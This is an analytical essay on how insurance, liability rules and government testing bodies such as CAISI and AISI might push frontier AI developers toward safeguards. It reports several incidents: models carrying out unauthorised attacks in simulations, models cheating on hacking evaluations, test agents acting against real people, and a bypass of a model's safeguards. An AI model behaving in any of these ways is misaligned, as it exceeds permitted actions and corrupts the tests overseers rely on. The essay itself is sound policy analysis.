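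The filing also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without a fixed limit. A developer that makes such a promise to a customer bears some of the cost itself when its model fails. This may encourage more care than an insurance policy would, as long as the developer can pay.

Google and Microsoft use captives, subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive can help a company budget for losses, but it has little independence. If Google's captive told Google to delay a model, Google could overrule it, and any claim would come out of Google's own money.

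None of these sources describes an insurer that made a frontier developer adopt a particular safeguard. An insurer may have done so privately, since policies above about $100 million get much more individual attention. But the premium saving, P in the earlier model, looks close to zero for most techniques aimed at catastrophic risk.

### Losses too large or too closely linked

Insurance works best when accidents happen independently. Suppose an insurer sells $1 million policies to 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a full claim in any year. It can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million, and will rarely see more than 130. Now suppose all the businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance that a defect in it leads to a full claim from every business. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but in a year when that happens the insurer owes $10 billion.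 The second case is a real concern because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

A single very large policy has the same problem. If a developer wants $20 billion of cover against a disaster with a 1% yearly chance, claims average $200 million a year, but the insurer needs $20 billion available at all times. If investors want an extra 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the capital alone costs $1 billion a year, and the premium has to be about six times the average yearly claims.

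*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that one company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance coverage. It said in 2025 that a sudden bill of that size could bankrupt the smaller frontier developers and perhaps OpenAI, though the leading developers have grown a lot since. Trout and colleagues similarly think that private insurers could cope with catastrophes in the low tens of billions of dollars but not much larger ones.

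Insurers can also withdraw cover suddenly. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion. Chicago's O'Hare Airport then paid more than 275 times as much for each dollar of cover, and construction projects stopped because lenders required insurance that nobody would sell, so the American government had to intervene. An AI disaster could have a similar effect, and *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) already raises concerns about insurers pulling back.

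### Nuclear power as a precedent

American utilities were largely unwilling to build nuclear power stations in the early 1950s because they could not get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made operators liable for accidents, required them to carry insurance and provided government money for larger losses. As *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) explains, the Act also capped the industry's liability at the amount of insurance available, so victims of a severe accident could lose more than anyone had to pay them.

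In return, insurers pooled their money in what is now American Nuclear Insurers. The pool employs nuclear engineers, inspects power stations and adds a surcharge where it finds weaknesses. Its ratings broadly agree with the government regulator's reports. A 1981 study worked backwards from premiums and found that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of running one reactor, while a government report had estimated once in 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, the insurers' figure means one accident every four years and the government's means one every 200. The actual accident record later proved much closer to the insurers' figure.

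Serious safety incidents at American reactors have fallen by more than a factor of ten. Trout gives insurers part of the credit, but the government regulator and an industry safety body oversee the same plants, so nobody can isolate the insurers' effect. The insurance pool has been profitable for decades, yet the most it will pay has not risen substantially since 1957, after adjusting for inflation. Coverage for AI catastrophes might likewise stay small even if insurers came to understand the risk.

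Other countries divide the cost of a nuclear accident into layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, under which private insurance provides at least €700 million, national funds at least €500 million and member states jointly at least €300 million. Applying this system to AI would require governments to define an AI incident, which is harder than defining a release of radiation. Frontier models also change much more from year to year than reactors do.

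### Compulsory cover with a government backstop

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, up to a fixed limit, and would have to buy insurance for that amount. It would be liable even if it had not been negligent, so insurers would gain less from legal manoeuvres and more from preventing accidents.

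His later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic risks, with a large amount of cover and no captives, because ordinary accidents already give developers and their customers fairly good reasons to take care. He would prefer developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If one of five members caused a $10 billion loss and they shared it equally, each would pay $2 billion, so each would have a strong reason to watch the others. But five companies are too few to spread a large loss well, and they might agree to be lenient with one another.

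A requirement to buy insurance also gives insurers a veto. If none will sell $20 billion of cover, the law either stops frontier development or forces the government to grant exemptions. Trout suggests that the government could, as a last resort, make insurers form a joint company to provide the cover.

Trout and colleagues suggest catastrophe bonds and a government backstop for losses above the private limit. Investors who buy a catastrophe bond earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A backstop is a government promise to pay the remaining losses. It would protect victims and make private insurers more willing to take part, but it could make developers less careful.

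Suppose a safeguard costs a developer $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard saves society $500 million a year on average, which is more than it costs, so the developer should adopt it. The table assumes that premiums fully reflect the risk.

| Arrangement | Loss that counts for the developer | Average yearly saving | Adopts the safeguard? |
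|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $60 billion of assets | $60 billion | $300 million | Yes |
| No insurance, $15 billion of assets | $15 billion | $75 million | No |
| $20 billion of compulsory cover, free backstop above it | $20 billion | $100 million | No |
| Same cover, but the government charges for the backstop according to risk | $100 billion | $500 million | Yes |

A free backstop makes the richer developer less careful, because it no longer fears losing everything it owns. The poorer developer becomes slightly more careful, because it previously had little to lose. The objection to a free backstop therefore gets stronger as developers grow richer.

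A flat fee would not solve this. The American Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund gets most of its money from a fixed tax on each barrel, so careful and careless companies pay at the same rate. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* suggests punitive damages, which exceed the victim's own loss, as another way to deal with harms that no company could pay for. A developer would pay extra for a smaller accident that it could survive.

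A risk-based fee would work only if the government could tell how much a safeguard reduces risk. If officials believed that the safeguard in the example only cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%, they would reduce the yearly fee by $80 million instead of $400 million. If the private insurer made the same mistake, its discount would be $20 million. The developer would then save $100 million, so it would not pay $200 million for the safeguard.

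## What public testing bodies have changed

Insurers and regulators can reward a safeguard fairly only if someone has measured how well it works. Two government bodies, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), now do some of this work for frontier AI. They test models for dangerous abilities and try to get past the models' safeguards, but they can't order developers to change anything.

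A public tester can create demand for safety techniques by finding flaws that developers then fix, publishing scores that customers use to choose between models, or supplying measures that laws or contracts refer to. So far, CAISI and AISI have had most of their visible effect by finding flaws.

### Flaws that developers fixed

In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new weaknesses that could have let a skilled attacker take control of a session and impersonate the user on other websites. Their attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

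AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, testing the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. The two teams met about once a week, and AISI sent more than a dozen detailed reports. In response, OpenAI changed the products, how it enforced its rules, and how it trained its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen for harmful requests and answers.

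Both bodies also tested the classifiers that protect Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several weaknesses. Anthropic patched some of them, but one was serious enough that the company redesigned the safeguard to address the whole class of problem. This is the clearest case of public testers changing which technique a developer used.

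These accounts come from the companies, which chose what to disclose. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, credits the tests with "concrete security improvements" in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), but refers readers to the companies' posts for details.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 systems, and the institute found weaknesses in every one. In a comparison of two models released six months apart, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards for some kinds of malicious request. An increase of that size would turn ten minutes of work into almost seven hours, which would deter a casual user but not a determined group.

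The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from government testing, because OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other tests. AISI also had help that a criminal would not have, including versions of the models with some protections removed. This let it find flaws quickly, but some of them would have been very hard for anyone else to find, so the number of reports probably overstates the immediate danger.

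Most of these fixes also benefited the developer. A weakness that lets criminals impersonate ChatGPT's users is bad for OpenAI's business, so the company had good reason to remove it once it knew. In terms of the earlier model, the developer learned from the test that B was larger than it had thought.

There is much less evidence that testers can persuade a developer to make an expensive change. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, that month because of unauthorised behaviour. AISI's findings may have contributed, but OpenAI could have made the same decision based on its own tests.

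### Scores that customers can compare

Face recognition has become more accurate under public testing by NIST. Companies voluntarily submit their software to NIST, which runs it on photographs the companies have never seen and publishes the error rates under each company's name. In *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 2*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018) tested 127 algorithms on a collection of 26.6 million photographs. The best algorithms failed to find a matching photograph in about 0.2% of searches, compared with 4% in 2014.

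Developers had switched to a much better kind of neural network in the meantime, so the scores were probably not the main cause of this twentyfold improvement. But the hidden photographs made it hard to do well by preparing for the test alone, so the improvement was almost certainly real for ordinary portraits.

Algorithms were less accurate on kinds of faces that NIST's test had left out. When the pandemic began, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) added digital masks to photographs for *Face Recognition Accuracy with Masks Using Pre-COVID-19 Algorithms*. The most accurate algorithms failed to confirm a person's identity about 5% of the time with masks, up from about 0.3% without them. Many otherwise competent algorithms failed 20% to 50% of the time. Some companies submitted much better software within months, though by then their customers needed software that could handle masks, whether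 or not NIST tested for it.

Carmakers have sometimes improved only the part of a car that a test measures. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier. In 2016 it repeated the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all earned a good rating on the driver's side. Only one did well enough to earn a good rating on the passenger's side. The institute then began to rate that side too.

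Crash ratings can be a useful guide to safety on the road. *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions* (Kahane, 1994) compared the US government's crash scores with records of fatal accidents. When two cars of equal weight collided head-on, a belted driver in a car with a good score was 20% to 25% less likely to die than one in a car with a poor score.

None of these studies measured how many customers chose a product for its score. Even a small effect on sales could matter to a frontier developer. If a good score raised sales by 1%, a company with $10 billion in annual sales and a 15% profit margin would earn an extra $15 million, enough to pay for the technique in the earlier worked example.

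AI testers have published little that customers could use to compare AI products. Before December 2025, the AI Security Institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. The full report warns against using it to compare specific models or developers. It shows that some safeguards are weaker than others but doesn't name the developers responsible for them.

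The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes some tests of named models. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists several from 2026, including tests of GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Most measure how well a model can hack, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* does. A security firm might buy a model because of a high hacking score, so publishing the score can reward the ability that worries the tester. Customers who want a safe model need scores for its safeguards and behaviour.

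Comparable scores are also hard to produce. AISI found in July 2026 that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, and the institute showed in other work that an agent's measured ability depends on how much computing power the tester lets it use.

CAISI's results have become harder to see. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. In July, however, AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI. The two bodies concluded that the model was worse at hacking than the leading American models.

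### The executive order of June 2026

A test can influence developers without reaching customers if a law or contract refers to it. The Orange Book's C2 class worked this way once a policy required agencies to use C2 systems. For AI, the nearest American equivalent is an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, explains the process:

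1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer work together to choose those partners, which can include operators of critical infrastructure.

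The order expressly rules out requiring a licence or any other permission before a release. Trump had refused to sign an earlier version in May because he feared it would slow American companies, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*.

The government therefore uses the benchmark to decide which models it asks to see, but no model has to meet a particular safety standard. This gives developers a reason to prepare for a review, though not necessarily to buy a better safeguard.

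Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that officials had finalized the tests by 3 August but did not say which measures they would use or how they would report results. Officials went over the rules with companies the next day. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participants would see the framework, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it was still unpublished on 10 September. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants.

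The government was already reviewing models before the framework was ready. It signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July and had early access to a Google model, as Forlini (2026) notes in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The order may therefore have formalised reviews that would have happened anyway. Without published results, outsiders can't tell whether the reviews since August have changed any safeguard.

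Secrecy is partly justified, because a public set of hacking tasks could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. But NIST keeps its test photographs secret and still publishes every company's error rate. The NSA could similarly keep the tasks secret and publish a simple grade for each model's safeguards.

The order also gives one official a lot of discretion. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers' money, assess the models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its discretion against companies it is in conflict with, such as Anthropic.

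### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government went beyond requests and imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June. Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners. The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

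Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a drawback for customers.

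If the 19-day suspension cost Anthropic $20 million a day in profit, the figure used in the earlier example of a delayed release, the total would be $380 million. The penalty for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million. The threat of losing sales is the most likely reason Anthropic produced the new classifier so quickly.

People disagree about whether it was necessary. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon reported Fable 5 finding, so the bypass had not unlocked anything uniquely dangerous. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic considered the model too risky to release publicly without safeguards, which makes any easy way around them a reasonable concern. A senior official told Fox Business that Anthropic had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously enough, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness'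 triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

The episode is strong evidence that a government can get a safeguard adopted by controlling access to the market. It is weaker evidence that public testing can do so, since a private company found the flaw and no published standard set how good the repair had to be. Anthropic has since begun work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for the severity of such bypasses. A regulator could use such a scale to decide when to act.

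### Access that depends on consent

AISI has no legal right to see an American model before its release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies not to give AISI the models until American officials had reviewed them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). A tester can therefore lose access even when the developer is willing to cooperate.

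A developer's consent matters less for open-weight models, which anyone can test once they are released, though by then testers can only warn the public. A government contract can include a right to test, but only for the systems that agencies buy.

Voluntary testing could still put pressure on reluctant developers, but only if customers understand the results and can see who refused. Suppose five developers know how safe their own models are. The safest publishes its result to win customers, who then assume that the other four are worse. The second safest now gains by publishing too, and so on until only the least safe stays silent. Under the White House framework, however, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer refused a review or passed it.

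Developers also have some legitimate reasons to be cautious, because testing can itself cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests some models with open internet access and part of their safety filtering switched off. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), staff discovered in July 2026 that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened its security. Any law requiring developers to hand over unprotected models would also need to require secure testing facilities.

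### From finding to fixing

Finding flaws does little good if nobody has time to fix them. If AI models found 5,000 flaws in open-source software but its maintainers had time to repair only 200, finding another 5,000 would protect hardly anyone.

Frontier developers should manage a much higher share. Many open-source maintainers are unpaid volunteers, while OpenAI has a large staff and was fixing its own product.

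The same problem could still affect safeguards as AISI and CAISI automate more of their testing. Some weaknesses require a redesign rather than just a patch, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. The number of flaws found is therefore a poor measure of a testing body's success. Better measures would be the share of serious flaws that developers fix within a set time, and how much longer the next attack takes.

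### Voluntary or compulsory testing

The best argument for voluntary testing is the quality of the access developers have given. Anthropic showed government testers early versions of its safeguards, internal documents and live classifier scores, and its staff spoke to the testers daily at critical times. OpenAI built special configurations for AISI. A law could require a developer to hand over a model, but it would be much harder to require engineers to be helpful. Companies might respond to such a law with lawyers and paperwork, as some did under the Orange Book.

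Voluntary testing can also start without a new law and change as quickly as the models do. A compulsory review might delay releases. If a developer had to wait the full 30 days, at $20 million a day, it would lose $600 million, though it would lose much less if the review ran alongside its own final tests.

The case for compulsory testing is that voluntary access covers the most cooperative developers, lasts only as long as they and their governments want it to, and lets a company decline if it expects a bad result. A rule that applied to everyone would also remove most of the competitive disadvantage of accepting a delay, at least among companies selling in the same country.

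Leading developers now support a larger government role in testing. Anthropic wants testing rules "codified in strong regulation", and OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems and strengthen CAISI. Both companies already cooperate with testers, so they would lose less from such a law than a developer that has avoided testers.

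For now, the White House prefers promises from AI developers. In September, six companies, including xAI, signed a commitment to stronger internal controls and independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They have since agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

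The Fable 5 case weakens the claim that the current American system is voluntary. A developer can decline a review, but it can't be sure that the government will leave its model on the market afterwards. A law with a published standard could burden developers less than that uncertainty does, even if it made testing compulsory.

A law could also combine the two approaches by giving CAISI a right to test every frontier model while keeping closer cooperation voluntary. The law could then give developers, for example, 90 days to say publicly whether they had fixed each serious flaw, with the technical details kept secret. Customers would learn which companies act on bad results, and CAISI could repeat its tests to check the developers' statements.
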